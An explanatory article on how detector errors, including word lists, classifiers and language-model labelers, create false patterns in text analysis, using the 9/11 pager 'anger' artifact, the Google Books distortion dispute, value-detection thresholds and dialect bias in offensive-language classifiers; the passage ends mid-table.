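# Telling detector artifacts from real findings when AI measures values in text

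## From labeled text to a reported finding

Automated text analysis uses software to sort texts by what they express, such as an emotion, a value, a political position or a kind of behavior. Social scientists have done this with word lists for decades and increasingly do it with language models. They count the resulting labels and report patterns, such as a value appearing more often in one group of texts than in another or an emotion becoming more common over time. The system that assigns the labels is a *detector*. It may be a word list, a classifier trained on examples, or a language model following a prompt. Researchers usually call a language model that grades another AI system's behavior a judge. All detectors make mistakes, and sometimes these mistakes produce a *detector artifact*, a pattern that the texts do not contain.

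### The pager messages of September 11

A well-documented case predates language models. In November 2009, WikiLeaks published the messages that more than 85,000 American pagers had received around 11 September 2001. Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, psychologists at the University of Mainz, used them in a 2010 paper to chart the emotions of that day. According to *Time*'s *Charting the Emotions of 9/11*, the raw material came to 573,000 lines and 6.4 million words, and ran from 6:45 a.m., two hours before the first plane struck, to 12:44 a.m. the next day. The team removed technical codes and sender data, which left about 29% of the text. They ran the rest through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words on its lists for psychological categories, such as sadness ("crying", "grief"), anxiety ("worried", "fearful") and anger ("hate", "annoyed"). They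 then calculated the percentage of these words in each five-minute block of the day.

Sadness words made up 0.25% to 0.5% of the text for most of the day and reached about 1% late in the evening. Anxiety words jumped with each piece of bad news and soon fell back. Anger words rose about tenfold, from about 0.25% at 8:45 a.m. to nearly 2.5% by the end. The researchers had expected a wave of sadness or fear and were "extremely surprised", according to Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010). They concluded that people "steadily became angrier", as quoted in the course handout *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*. The university's announcement went further and linked the anger to the discrimination and confrontational politics of the following years.

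Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University who studies courage, downloaded the same messages to look for signs of it. LIWC adds up words over a whole block of text, but Pury opened the messages in Excel, which shows them one line at a time. She soon noticed one message that recurred thousands of times, as she told the Association for Psychological Science in *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*.

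In her letter *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) reports searching 280,074 text messages for every word on LIWC's anger list and finding 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical messages to a single pager. Each message was an instruction to reboot a Windows NT machine and included the machine's name and location, the word "CRITICAL", and the date and time. LIWC's anger list included "critical" because a critical person disparages others, but in these messages the word meant "urgent".

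The reboot messages distorted the anger curve because their share of the traffic grew during the day. The first went out at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. they were arriving at a steady 46 every five minutes. People sent fewer messages from the afternoon on, so reboot messages made up about a sixth of the total in the final block. Pury's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Each reboot message contained one anger word, while other messages sent after the first attack averaged 0.039. Averaged over all messages in the final block, the reboot messages contributed about 0.167 anger words per message and the others about 0.033, so automated fault reports produced about five-sixths of the "anger" at the day's peak.

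With that one pager removed, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message fell from .84 to .20. Within the period after the first attack, it was .08, too small to tell apart from zero. Anger words per message still roughly doubled when the first plane hit, from 0.019 to 0.039, and then stayed about level. That result depends on the word list having classified the other 10,650 anger words correctly, which removing one pager does not establish.

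The original team, Back, Küfner and Egloff, replied within four days in *Automatic or the people?* (2011) and conceded the point. They said they had not foreseen that automatic messages could be wrongly counted as anger and also "show a non-random time course" (quoted in Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*). They stood by their results for sadness and anxiety, and by the jump in anger after the first attack.

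### Texts, labels, counts and claims

Getting from the pager messages to the sentence about angrier Americans takes four steps. Someone gathers the texts, a detector labels them, an analyst turns the labels into a count or a share, and an author makes a claim about the world.

Mistakes in labeling get most of the attention, but mistakes in counting and in drawing conclusions matter as much. LIWC reports anger words as a share of all words, and that share can rise because anger words become more frequent or because other words become scarcer. Savage and Torgler (2011), in *The emergence of emotions and pro-social and religious sentiments*, used absolute counts from the same pager data and included positive emotions and helpfulness alongside the negative emotions. They reported that positive and pro-social messages came first and that negative ones followed, more slowly and at a lower level.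 Pacific Standard's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001*, which appeared before Pury's correction, quoted two psychologists whose objections would apply even if the detector were perfect. Steven Neuberg pointed out that pager users may be unusual people and that grief may stop someone from paging anyone at all, and Abraham Rutchick wanted to see September 10 for comparison.

Suppose careful human readers go through 1,000 messages and mark 100 as expressing anger. Their verdicts are the *reference labels*, the standard against which researchers judge a detector. The detector then flags 80 of the 100 angry messages and 45 of the 900 others, for a total of 125.

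| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of texts in a group that express the emotion or value | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| True positive rate | Share of texts expressing it that the detector flags | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of texts not expressing it that the detector flags anyway | 45 of 900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that do express it | 80 of 125 = 64% |
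| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two labelers beyond what chance would give | 0.675 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. The detector and the readers agree on 935 of 1,000 messages, but most messages are not angry, so even careless labelers would agree most of the time. If one labeler flagged 12.5% of messages at random and another flagged 10%, they would agree on 80% of them (0.125 × 0.10 for the shared flags plus 0.875 × 0.90 for the shared non-flags). Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (0.935 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the readers on 90% of these messages but have a kappa of 0.

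Most reported findings concern a *group difference*, the prevalence in one set of texts minus the prevalence in another, such as evening messages against morning ones or one political party's speeches against the other's. A single accuracy figure is little help in judging whether such a difference is right. By Pury's count, LIWC's anger list had a precision of at most 64% on the pager messages, the same as in the example above. Reboot messages added nothing to the false positive rate before 11:42 a.m. but pushed it to at least a sixth by midnight. This is *differential error*, where error rates differ between the groups being compared. Errors spread evenly over the day would have raised the measured level of anger without adding an upward trend.

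Reference labels can be wrong too. Readers will have no trouble labeling a server fault, but they may well disagree about whether a message such as "Get out of there NOW" expresses fear, anger, or neither.

Values leave still more room for disagreement. Psychologists use the word for broad goals that people treat as guiding principles, as opposed to passing feelings or opinions on a single question. The main scheme for labeling them comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who with colleagues in 2012 distinguished 19 values: self-direction (of thought and of action), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power (over people and over resources), face, security (personal and societal), tradition, conformity (to rules and to other people's expectations), humility, benevolence (being dependable and being caring) and universalism (concern for all people, for nature, and tolerance). A text expresses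 a value when it appeals to that goal, whether or not its author holds the value. For example, a council notice that tells residents to lock their doors appeals to personal security, but nobody can infer from it what the clerk who typed it cares about.

Before a detector can label "security" or "benevolence", someone has to settle on a *construct*, a concept specified by a definition and a coding rule. The rule decides whether a plea to save a forest for one's grandchildren expresses concern for nature, care for family, or both. Pury could find her error by searching for a single word, but there is no equally easy search for an error about where benevolence ends and universalism begins.

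### Four explanations for a surprising pattern

Suppose the labels show an unexpected pattern. The texts may really differ in that way. The pattern may also be a detector artifact, or a *corpus artifact*, which comes from how the texts were collected, such as duplicates or a changing mix of sources, and would appear even if every label were right. Or it may be due to chance in which texts were sampled. These explanations look the same on a chart, but further tests on the data can distinguish them.

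| Explanation | People relabel the same texts correctly | Analyst removes duplicates or reweights the sources | Same detector, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | Pattern stays | Pattern stays | Pattern stays |
| Detector artifact | Disappears | Usually stays | Usually stays |
| Corpus artifact | Stays | Disappears | Returns if the collection method is the same |
| Chance | Stays | No consistent effect | Disappears |

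Reweighting means computing the prevalence separately for each kind of source and then combining the results in fixed proportions, so that a change in the mix of sources isn't mistaken for a change in the texts. The last column shows why replication alone is weak protection. A word list that counts "critical" as anger will consistently make the same error on next month's messages.

A statistically significant result is only evidence against chance as the explanation. The original correlation of .84 between time and anger had a p-value below .001, meaning that random scatter would almost never produce one so strong. That was true, but the test could not show that the rise came from a computer running on a schedule.

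The pager case mixes the two kinds of artifact, and both tests detect it. If a reader had marked each reboot message "not anger", most of the rise would have vanished, as a detector artifact should. If Pury had kept one copy of the message and deleted the other 5,973, leaving LIWC's mistake in place, the rise would also have vanished, as a corpus artifact should. The rise required both faults. If LIWC had mislabeled "critical" only in the occasional human message, the error would have added a little noise. If LIWC had scored the thousands of copies as neutral, they would, if anything, have made the day look calmer by adding messages without adding anger. Correct relabeling alone would therefore leave a small corpus artifact, because neutral machine messages would make up a sixth of the final block and anger per message there would come out about a sixth too low.

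An analyst can't draw a new sample of September 11, but can still test for chance by splitting the material in half at random and checking whether both halves show the pattern. The result depends on what is split. If the analyst had split the messages, each half would have contained some 3,000 reboot notices, and the rise would have seemed to replicate. Splitting by pager instead would have put all the notices in one half, so the steep rise would have appeared there and been nearly absent from the other half, a clear sign of a problem.

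### A disputed case in Google Books

The pager dispute ended almost at once because both sides could read the message that caused it. Disputes over corpus artifacts are harder to settle when no one has a full list of what the corpus contains.

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (July 2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues looked for cognitive distortions in more than 14 million books from Google's scanning project. These are the inaccurate and overly negative habits of thought that go with depression and anxiety, such as being sure that a meeting will be a disaster. Their detector was a list of 241 short English phrases, including "everyone thinks", "still feels" and "I am a", with separate lists for Spanish and German. It counted a phrase regardless of context, so "I am a loser" and "I am a lady" scored the same. In American books,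 the phrases declined for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then climbed to almost two standard deviations above nearly all levels since 1900. They began rising in Spanish books in 1984 and in German books in 2007. Bollen and colleagues raised the possibility that whole societies had become more prone to distorted thinking, and pointed to economic change and social media.

Benjamin Schmidt, a historian then at New York University, objected on Twitter within days. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarizes his argument that older books entered the collection when Google scanned library shelves, newer ones came through agreements with publishers, and the mix shifted sharply toward fiction around 2000. Novels contain a lot of thinking and feeling, but they also often mention toes and hair, and by his account those words rose too. His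 most instructive example is the spike in "thou", "thy" and "thee" around 2016, which coincides with a surge in reprints of old books. Every label behind that spike is correct because the words are on the page, but people had not gone back to saying them.

A formal letter followed in November, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald's *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (2021). According to a reply to the letter, it showed that the more typical a word is of fiction, the more its frequency had risen, and that the frequency of the distortion phrases rose and fell with that of the ordinary words in them.

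In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) defended their findings but agreed that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall, so a larger share of fiction raises the overall rate. They estimated that this effect produced a 16% increase between 1980 and 2019, which they said was much less than the rise they had observed. The 16% is plausible given the estimate in *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, a study of the same collection by Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021), including Bollen. They estimated that fiction grew from about 5% of the database up to 1975 to about 35% in recent years. If nothing else changed, that shift would raise the overall rate of the phrases by between 14% and 25%, depending on which year's mix of books is taken as "English overall".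 Readers cannot easily compare this with the observed rise, because the original curves are in standard deviations and the reply does not convert them to percentages.

The reply makes two other arguments, which differ a good deal in strength. The first is that the distortion phrases rose well above a baseline from the original paper, which used 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases with the same lengths and the same tilt toward recent books. Bollen and colleagues say that this baseline controls for changes in the mix of books. That is true only if the random phrases lean toward fiction as much as "everyone thinks" does, and they were matched only on length and recency. A fairer comparison would have used random phrases that were also 43% more common in fiction.

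The second argument is much better because it uses the test in the table above. Bollen and colleagues subtracted Google's whole fiction collection from the English counts and redrew the curve, which hardly changed. If the growth of novels had produced the surge, removing fiction should have shrunk it a great deal, so this result is strong evidence against fiction as the full explanation.

It is a weaker answer to Schmidt's wider complaint, about where the books came from. Scheffer and colleagues warn that the English collection minus its fiction category still cannot be considered free of fiction. Memoirs, self-help books and reprints also remain, and any of these categories could have grown once publishers replaced libraries as the source. Checking would require a catalogue, and Schmidt said in a tweet, reproduced in Benzon's (2021) blog post on the study, that Google's newest version of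 the collection seemed to be "basically undocumented". A count in a library collection that has subject classes, with each class's share held fixed, would be more convincing. The Broadstreet post recommends a tool that Schmidt helped build for making such counts in the HathiTrust digital library.

Nobody in the exchange tested the detector by having people read a few hundred instances of "I am a" from 1975 and from 2015 and judge how many express distorted thinking. Bollen and colleagues had reason to trust the list because experts in cognitive-behavioral therapy had vetted it and earlier work had found its phrases more often in the language of people with depression than in a random sample. The earlier work shows that the phrases can separate two groups of people in the present, but not that they mean the same thing in books forty years apart. The surge in the phrases probably does not come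 from novels alone, but the claim that it reflects a change in the psychology of whole societies remains unsupported.

### Why surprise calls for stronger evidence

Scheffer and colleagues reported a second striking pattern from the same books. At a peak in 1980, words to do with rationality outnumbered words to do with intuition by about three to one, and forty years later the two were roughly even. A commentary that Bownds (2022) quotes called these effects "extraordinarily large" and remarked that, taken as changes in actual language use, they would be enormous shifts in human experience. The remark is more than a raised eyebrow. How much a pattern should convince anyone depends on how likely it was before the data came in, and the odds form of Bayes' rule says by how much:

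odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the difference is real ÷ probability of the evidence if the detector is at fault)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If both explanations predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the evidence favors neither.

In an invented example that ignores chance and corpus artifacts, a language model labels far more appeals to tradition in posts by twenty-year-olds than in posts by seventy-year-olds. Before seeing this result, the researcher would have put the probability of a real difference that large at 2%, and the probability of a detector error that produces the same pattern at 10%. The model might, for example, read ironic uses of "traditional" as sincere. Either explanation would produce the observed pattern, so the odds that the difference is real remain 2 to 10, or 1 to 5.

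The researcher now runs the same model on a new batch of posts, and the difference appears again. This had perhaps a 95% chance of happening under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 5.

Next, people who do not know the authors' ages relabel a sample from both groups, and the difference holds up. If the difference is real, this result had a 90% chance of happening. If the model's mistakes produced the difference, the result had perhaps a 5% chance, because human readers may miss the irony too. The ratio of these chances is 18, which raises the odds that the difference is real to 18 to 5, or a probability of about 78%. That is fairly high, but most people would want a higher probability before making the difference a headline finding.

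If the same model had found more appeals to tradition among the seventy-year-olds, the researcher might have started with a 50% chance of a real difference and the same 10% chance of a detector error. The odds would then start at 5 to 1, and the same relabeling would raise them to 90 to 1. To reach odds of 20 to 1, this expected finding needs evidence that is four times as likely under a real difference as under a detector error, while the surprising finding needs evidence that is a hundred times as likely.

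Researchers should write down the starting odds before the result comes in, because surprise wears off quickly. Back and his colleagues had expected sadness and found anger. Within weeks of publication, other psychologists were telling reporters why theory would predict anger, and Pury herself recalled that the findings "made sense to me when I read them". Those explanations would have fitted any chart with the same shape, whether it showed a rise in human anger or the output of a faulty computer.

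## How detector errors change differences between groups

The odds in the tradition example depended on a guess about how likely the detector's errors were to produce the pattern. Simple arithmetic can improve that guess, because the error rates in each group determine how far the measured difference between groups will be from the true one.

### Equal error rates shrink a difference

The share of texts that a detector flags has two parts: texts that express the value and that the detector catches, and texts that don't express it and that the detector flags by mistake. With tpr for the true positive rate and fpr for the false positive rate:

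measured share = tpr × prevalence + fpr × (1 − prevalence)

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example in which a value appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% of sentences in news. The detector finds half of the sentences that express the value (tpr 0.50) and flags 5% of those that don't (fpr 0.05). In manifestos, it flags 7% of all sentences correctly and 4.3% by mistake, for a total of 11.3%. In news, it flags 3% correctly and 4.7% by mistake, for a total of 7.7%. The two measured shares average 9.5%, close to the true average of 10%, but the measured difference between them is only 3.6 points, compared with a true difference of 8.

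Rearranging the formula gives measured share = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × prevalence. If both groups have the same error rates, the lone fpr drops out when one share is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (tpr − fpr) × true difference

In the example, that is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points. As long as the detector flags texts with the value more often than texts without it, equal error rates can shrink a difference but can't create or reverse one.

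This shrinkage happens only with yes-or-no labels. If a detector rated anger from 0 to 100 with some random noise, the noise would raise about as many scores as it lowered, so the difference between group averages would stay about the same. With yes-or-no labels, a detector can err only by missing the value in a text that has it or by flagging a text that doesn't. The group with more of the value therefore loses more flags to misses and gains fewer by mistake.

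### Unequal error rates create and reverse differences

Suppose a value appears in 5% of the texts in each of two groups, and the detector finds half of those texts in each group. Its false positive rate is 0.08 in the first group and 0.03 in the second. Adding true and false positives gives measured shares of 2.5% + 7.6% = 10.1% and 2.5% + 2.85% = 5.35%. The value looks almost twice as common in the first group, but the whole gap of 4.75 percentage points comes from the difference in false positive rates.

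With 10,000 texts per group, this gap is more than twelve times its standard error, so chance alone would almost never produce it. About 240 texts per group would be enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Collecting more texts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The problem is also hard to spot from the detector's accuracy, which is 90% for the first group and 95% for the second.

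Detector errors can also reverse a real difference. Suppose a value appears in 8% of group A's texts and 5% of group B's, and the detector has a false positive rate of 2% for A and 6% for B. If the true positive rate is 50% for both, the measured shares are 5.8% for A and 8.2% for B, so A appears to trail by 2.4 points when it actually leads by 3. Econometricians call errors that depend on the variables under study non-classical. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), such errors can bias a result in any direction and even reverse it.

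All these cases follow from one formula, which is exact for any two groups:

measured difference = (average tpr − average fpr) × true difference + tpr gap × average prevalence + fpr gap × (1 − average prevalence)

The averages are over the two groups, and each gap is the first group's rate minus the second's. The formula shows that false positives matter most for rare values. At a prevalence of 5%, a ten-point gap in true positive rates moves the measured difference by half a point, while the same gap in false positive rates moves it by 9.5 points. Individual values usually appear in fewer than 5% of sentences. In Yeste and Rosso's texts, experts found an average of 0.58 values per sentence across 19 categories, which is an average prevalence of about 3% per category.

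A detector's errors can distort the difference between groups even when they average zero overall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper about using language models in place of survey respondents, gives an example in which a model's answers are slightly too high for one group and too low by the same amount for another. If the groups are the same size, the errors average zero across the whole sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice that amount. The same problem can affect comparisons between things other than groups of people. In a clinical example, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) requires a model used to detect side effects in patient records to err equally often for both treatments and for short and long hospital stays. If the error rate changes with the length of stay, the analysis can show a trend over time that doesn't exist.

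### The break-even question

Researchers rarely know their detector's error rates in each group when a surprising result comes in. They can still ask how large a gap in false positive rates would produce the whole finding. Setting the true difference to zero and the true positive rates equal gives:

break-even gap = measured difference ÷ (1 − prevalence)

For the shares of 11.3% and 7.7% above, and a prevalence of 10% in both groups, the break-even gap is 3.6 ÷ 0.9 = 4 points. Three quite different situations would then produce exactly the same counts:

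| What differs between the groups | Prevalence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Measured shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | 14% and 6% | 50% in both | 5% in both | 11.3% and 7.7% |
| False positives | 10% in both | 50% in both | 7% and 3% | 11.3% and 7.7% |
| True positives | 10% in both | 68% and 32% | 5% in both | 11.3% and 7.7% |

In the last row, the gap in false positive rates would have to be 36 points to explain the whole finding, which would be unusual for a detector. In the middle row, a gap of 4 points is enough. The exact prevalence hardly matters when a value is rare. At 2%, for example, the break-even gap would be 3.7 points. As a rule of thumb for rare values, a gap in false positive rates about as large as the finding can explain all of it.

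Whether a gap of that size is plausible depends on the detector and the texts. In the pager messages, the reboot notices alone created a gap of about 17 points between morning and midnight. A researcher whose finding has a break-even gap of 4 points should therefore initially consider detector error fairly likely, while one whose break-even gap is 40 points can usually consider it unlikely. If the true positive rates also differ in the same direction, a smaller gap in false positive rates is enough to explain the finding.

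### How the threshold sets the total

Yeste and Rosso measured these effects on data from ValueEval'24, a public competition in value detection. The data consists of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, which the organizers machine-translated into English. Experts had marked which of Schwartz's 19 values each sentence appeals to. Yeste and Rosso trained a detector on one part of the data, tuned it on another and tested it on 14,569 held-out sentences, 1,403 of them from manifestos. Their main detector averages the output of three models based on DeBERTa, a language model built for classifying text, and scores about as well as the competition's best entries on the English translation.

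For every sentence and value, the detector computes a probability, and a *threshold* turns that probability into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sentences that express a value but also flags more of those that don't. The competition ranked detectors by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate for one value into a single score between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages this score over all 19 values. Yeste and Rosso kept the detector the same and changed only the threshold:

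| Threshold | Macro-F1 | Value mentions, compared with the experts' total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every value | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| One threshold for all values, chosen for the best macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| One per value, chosen to match the experts' share | 0.336 | Within 1% |

The last two rows have practically the same benchmark score, but their totals differ by more than a quarter.

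Tuning for F1 inflates the count because sentences that the detector correctly leaves unflagged don't count toward F1. When a value is rare, F1 is therefore highest at a low threshold. Yeste and Rosso's F1 threshold fell between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on the training run. On the tuning data, only 18% to 20% of the sentences with probabilities in that range expressed the value. A threshold of 0.5 makes the count too low, because few sentences reach a probability that high for a rare value.

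The matching threshold makes the detector's errors cancel. If the experts marked a value in 5% of the tuning sentences, the detector flags the 5% with the highest probabilities, so it makes as many false flags as misses. With a true positive rate of 50%, for example, the misses are 2.5% of all sentences. The false flags are also 2.5% of all sentences, which is a false positive rate of 2.6% because only 95% of the sentences lack the value.

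That balance holds only where the value is as common as in the tuning data. With the same two rates, a group with a true prevalence of 10% gets a measured share of 7.4%, and a group with a true prevalence of 2% gets 3.6%. Yeste and Rosso saw totals drift this way in individual languages. With matching thresholds, a language's total was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%, although the errors nearly canceled over the whole corpus.

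### Two errors that canceled

Yeste and Rosso then compared manifestos with news on each of the 19 values. In the expert labels, nine of the differences were statistically significant. Manifestos appealed more often to concern for all people (10.2 points more), nature, societal security, stimulation and power over resources, while news appealed more often to four other values, including hedonism, by smaller margins.

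The slope of a straight line fitted to the measured and expert differences summarizes how well the detector preserved differences between groups. A slope of 1 means that differences keep their size on average, and a slope of 0.6 means that a 10-point difference is measured as 6 points on average. For the genre differences, the slope was 0.72 with the 0.5 threshold, 1.17 with the F1 threshold and 0.96 with matching thresholds. The F1 threshold increased a 4.8-point difference in stimulation to 8.5 points. With matching thresholds, all 19 measured differences were within sampling noise of the expert differences.

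The 0.96 is suspiciously good, because this detector misses about half of the real cases, and equal error rates across groups would have cut the differences roughly in half. The error rates were unequal in a way that offset this shrinkage. For concern for all people, the detector wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without the value, but only 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found 55% of the real cases in manifestos and 41% in news.

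With these rates, the formula shows how the errors offset each other. Shrinkage reduces the true difference of 10.2 points to about 4.3. The gap in false positives adds back almost 5 points, and the gap in true positives adds about 1. The result is between 10 and 11 points for any average prevalence from 5% to 15%, very close to the true difference.

Across the 19 values, the more a value skewed toward manifestos, the more the detector's false flags for it did too (a rank correlation of 0.78). One likely reason is that a document full of appeals to fairness also contains many sentences that use the same vocabulary without making the appeal. Another is that the curators kept only the dominant values of each sentence, so some "false" flags may mark a secondary value that is present. The two errors may not cancel in another corpus. A standard correction that assumes equal error rates undid the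 balance and inflated the genre differences up to 3.9-fold.

Differences between languages were less well preserved. Nine languages make 36 pairs, which gives 684 comparisons across 19 values, and 126 of these were significant in the expert labels. With matching thresholds, these differences shrank to 58% of their size on average, and the detector found only about half of the significant ones. No threshold preserved more than 70%. The detector produced no significant difference with the wrong sign.

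The language results are harder to interpret than the genre results because a separate team labeled each language. The French and English teams found a value in 30% of their sentences, and the Hebrew team found one in 86%. A detector that applied one standard to all nine languages would have appeared to shrink differences between the languages when it was only leaving out differences in how the teams labeled. Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions when they compared each value's share of all value mentions. This comparison adjusts for how readily a team labels values overall, but not for how readily it labels a particular value. Machine translation may also have blurred some differences before the text reached the detector.

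The comparison of manifestos with news is better supported. The ranking of values barely changes when each manifesto is compared only with news in its own language, which a single team labeled. The main weakness is that the test set contains only 56 manifestos, all from the same collection as the tuning data.

### A language model reverses a difference

Yeste and Rosso also asked Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, to label the sentences. They gave it some labeled examples and first used a filter to decide whether a sentence expressed any value. Gemma counted 61% too many value mentions. It also reversed the difference between manifestos and news for stimulation, the value of excitement, novelty and challenge. The experts found stimulation in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, but Gemma flagged 1.7% and 4.9%.

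If every flag in the manifestos was correct, Gemma still found only a quarter of the real cases there (1.7 of 6.9 points), and if some were wrong, it found fewer. In news, at most 2.1 of its 4.9 points can be correct, so more than half of its flags were wrong. A researcher who had only Gemma's labels might have concluded that newspapers appeal to excitement more than politicians do, and with thousands of sentences the result would have looked reliable.

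The reversal also appeared on the tuning data and without the filter, so it wasn't specific to the test set. But it was found with only one set of examples in the prompt, and Gemma-2-9B was the best of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that fit on one modest graphics card. The case shows that a language model can reverse a value difference, but it is poor evidence of how often the much larger models of late 2026 do so. In another study of the same corpus, Yeste and Rosso found that models of up to 123 billion parameters, prompted without examples, labeled sentences no better than a trained classifier, but they did not check those models' counts.

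### Differential error by dialect

The best-known case of error rates that differ between groups of people is offensive language detection. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labeled tweets and compared their errors on tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English.

In one collection, the classifier wrongly called 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In the other, the corresponding rates for wrongly calling tweets abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem in the first collection, where it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). That collection's creators had gathered tweets by searching for terms from a hate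 speech database, so non-offensive ones were scarce. With a 46.3% error rate on non-offensive tweets, accuracy for African American English could reach 94.3% only if those tweets made up at most about 12% of the tweets in the dialect.

Sap and colleagues then ran the first classifier on a much larger set of tweets not selected for offensive words. On average, it gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, and tweets in white-aligned English 18.5%. The 37-point gap in false positive rates is more than large enough to produce this 20-point difference, but it was measured on the preselected tweets and may be smaller in ordinary ones. They assumed that neither dialect is inherently more toxic, and acknowledged that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

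The reference labels had the same bias. When Sap and colleagues told crowdworkers a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race, the average rating of how offensive tweets in African American English could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The crowdworkers who labeled the original collections didn't have this information, so they probably marked some harmless tweets as offensive. Whenever a classifier made the same mistake, the comparison counted its label as correct. The false positive rates for the dialect are therefore probably too low.

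Classifiers can also learn the same kind of error from labels produced by language models. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) trained classifiers on labels from GPT-4 and Llama-3 and again found higher false positive rates for African American English. Naming the dialect in the prompt made the models flag more tweets written in it, whereas naming it to the crowdworkers had made them flag fewer.

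Such errors can also look like a finding about society. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied emotion detectors on 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. Of the tweets that did not express anger, SpanEmo, a popular detector, wrongly labeled 60% of those with many features of African American English as angry, compared with 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets in the dialect. Across neighborhoods, the detectors' predictions of anger rose with the share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27).

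A map of these predictions would seem to show that some neighborhoods are angrier than others. If 15% of tweets expressed anger everywhere, SpanEmo's errors alone would create a 30-point gap in predicted anger between a neighborhood where every tweet was in the dialect and one where none were. Real neighborhoods are mixed, and Dorn and colleagues did not estimate how much of the correlation would remain if every label were correct. Their error rates are also rough, because only one or two African American annotators judged each tweet in the dialect.

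Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ruled out a real difference by writing each text in both dialects with the same content. All 19 language models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labeled the African American versions angry more often, by 15 points on average, and this gap was statistically significant in nine of them. Eighteen models also labeled those versions toxic more often, by 9 points on average. Törnberg used only 20 pairs of messages and composed them by applying a list of dialect features, so the gaps may differ in size in messages that people actually write.

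The direction of the error can vary between detectors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 points higher for Chicano English than for standard English, while another filter was slightly more likely to let toxic prompts through when they were in dialect. A researcher therefore can't assume that a detector overstates toxicity in every dialect and subtract a fixed amount.

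Rewording a detector's instructions may only move its threshold for flagging text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, including GPT-4o, on 300 posts with slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Agreement with community members was worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, with Cohen's kappa near or below zero for almost every system. Chance and Chang then added a sentence to the instructions of another system, ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the average probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts too (by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones). Chance and Chang concluded that ShieldGemma had become more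 lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart.

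## How findings depend on the choice of model and prompt

Researchers who use a language model as a detector pick a model, write a prompt, choose the sampling settings (chiefly the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word) and decide how to turn the written answer into a label. Each combination of these choices, called a *configuration*, is in effect a separate detector with its own error rates in each group, so two researchers with the same texts and the same coding rule can measure different gaps between the groups.

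The rule for reading a model's answer also affects the findings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with several wordings of the instructions. Across four wordings, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving one. Messing excluded that wording because scoring the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

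### Three models and the same tweets

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared three small open models on tweets that people had already labeled. Each model was tested with four prompts: a plain instruction, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labeling function, and one that let it reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each model put in a category.

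| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, plain prompt | 43.0 | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Hate speech, range over four prompts | | 36.6–47.0 | 65.0–75.2 | 67.8–70.6 |
| Against abortion, plain prompt | 67.5 | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Against abortion, range over four prompts | | 25.0–29.6 | 37.1–53.9 | 40.7–47.1 |

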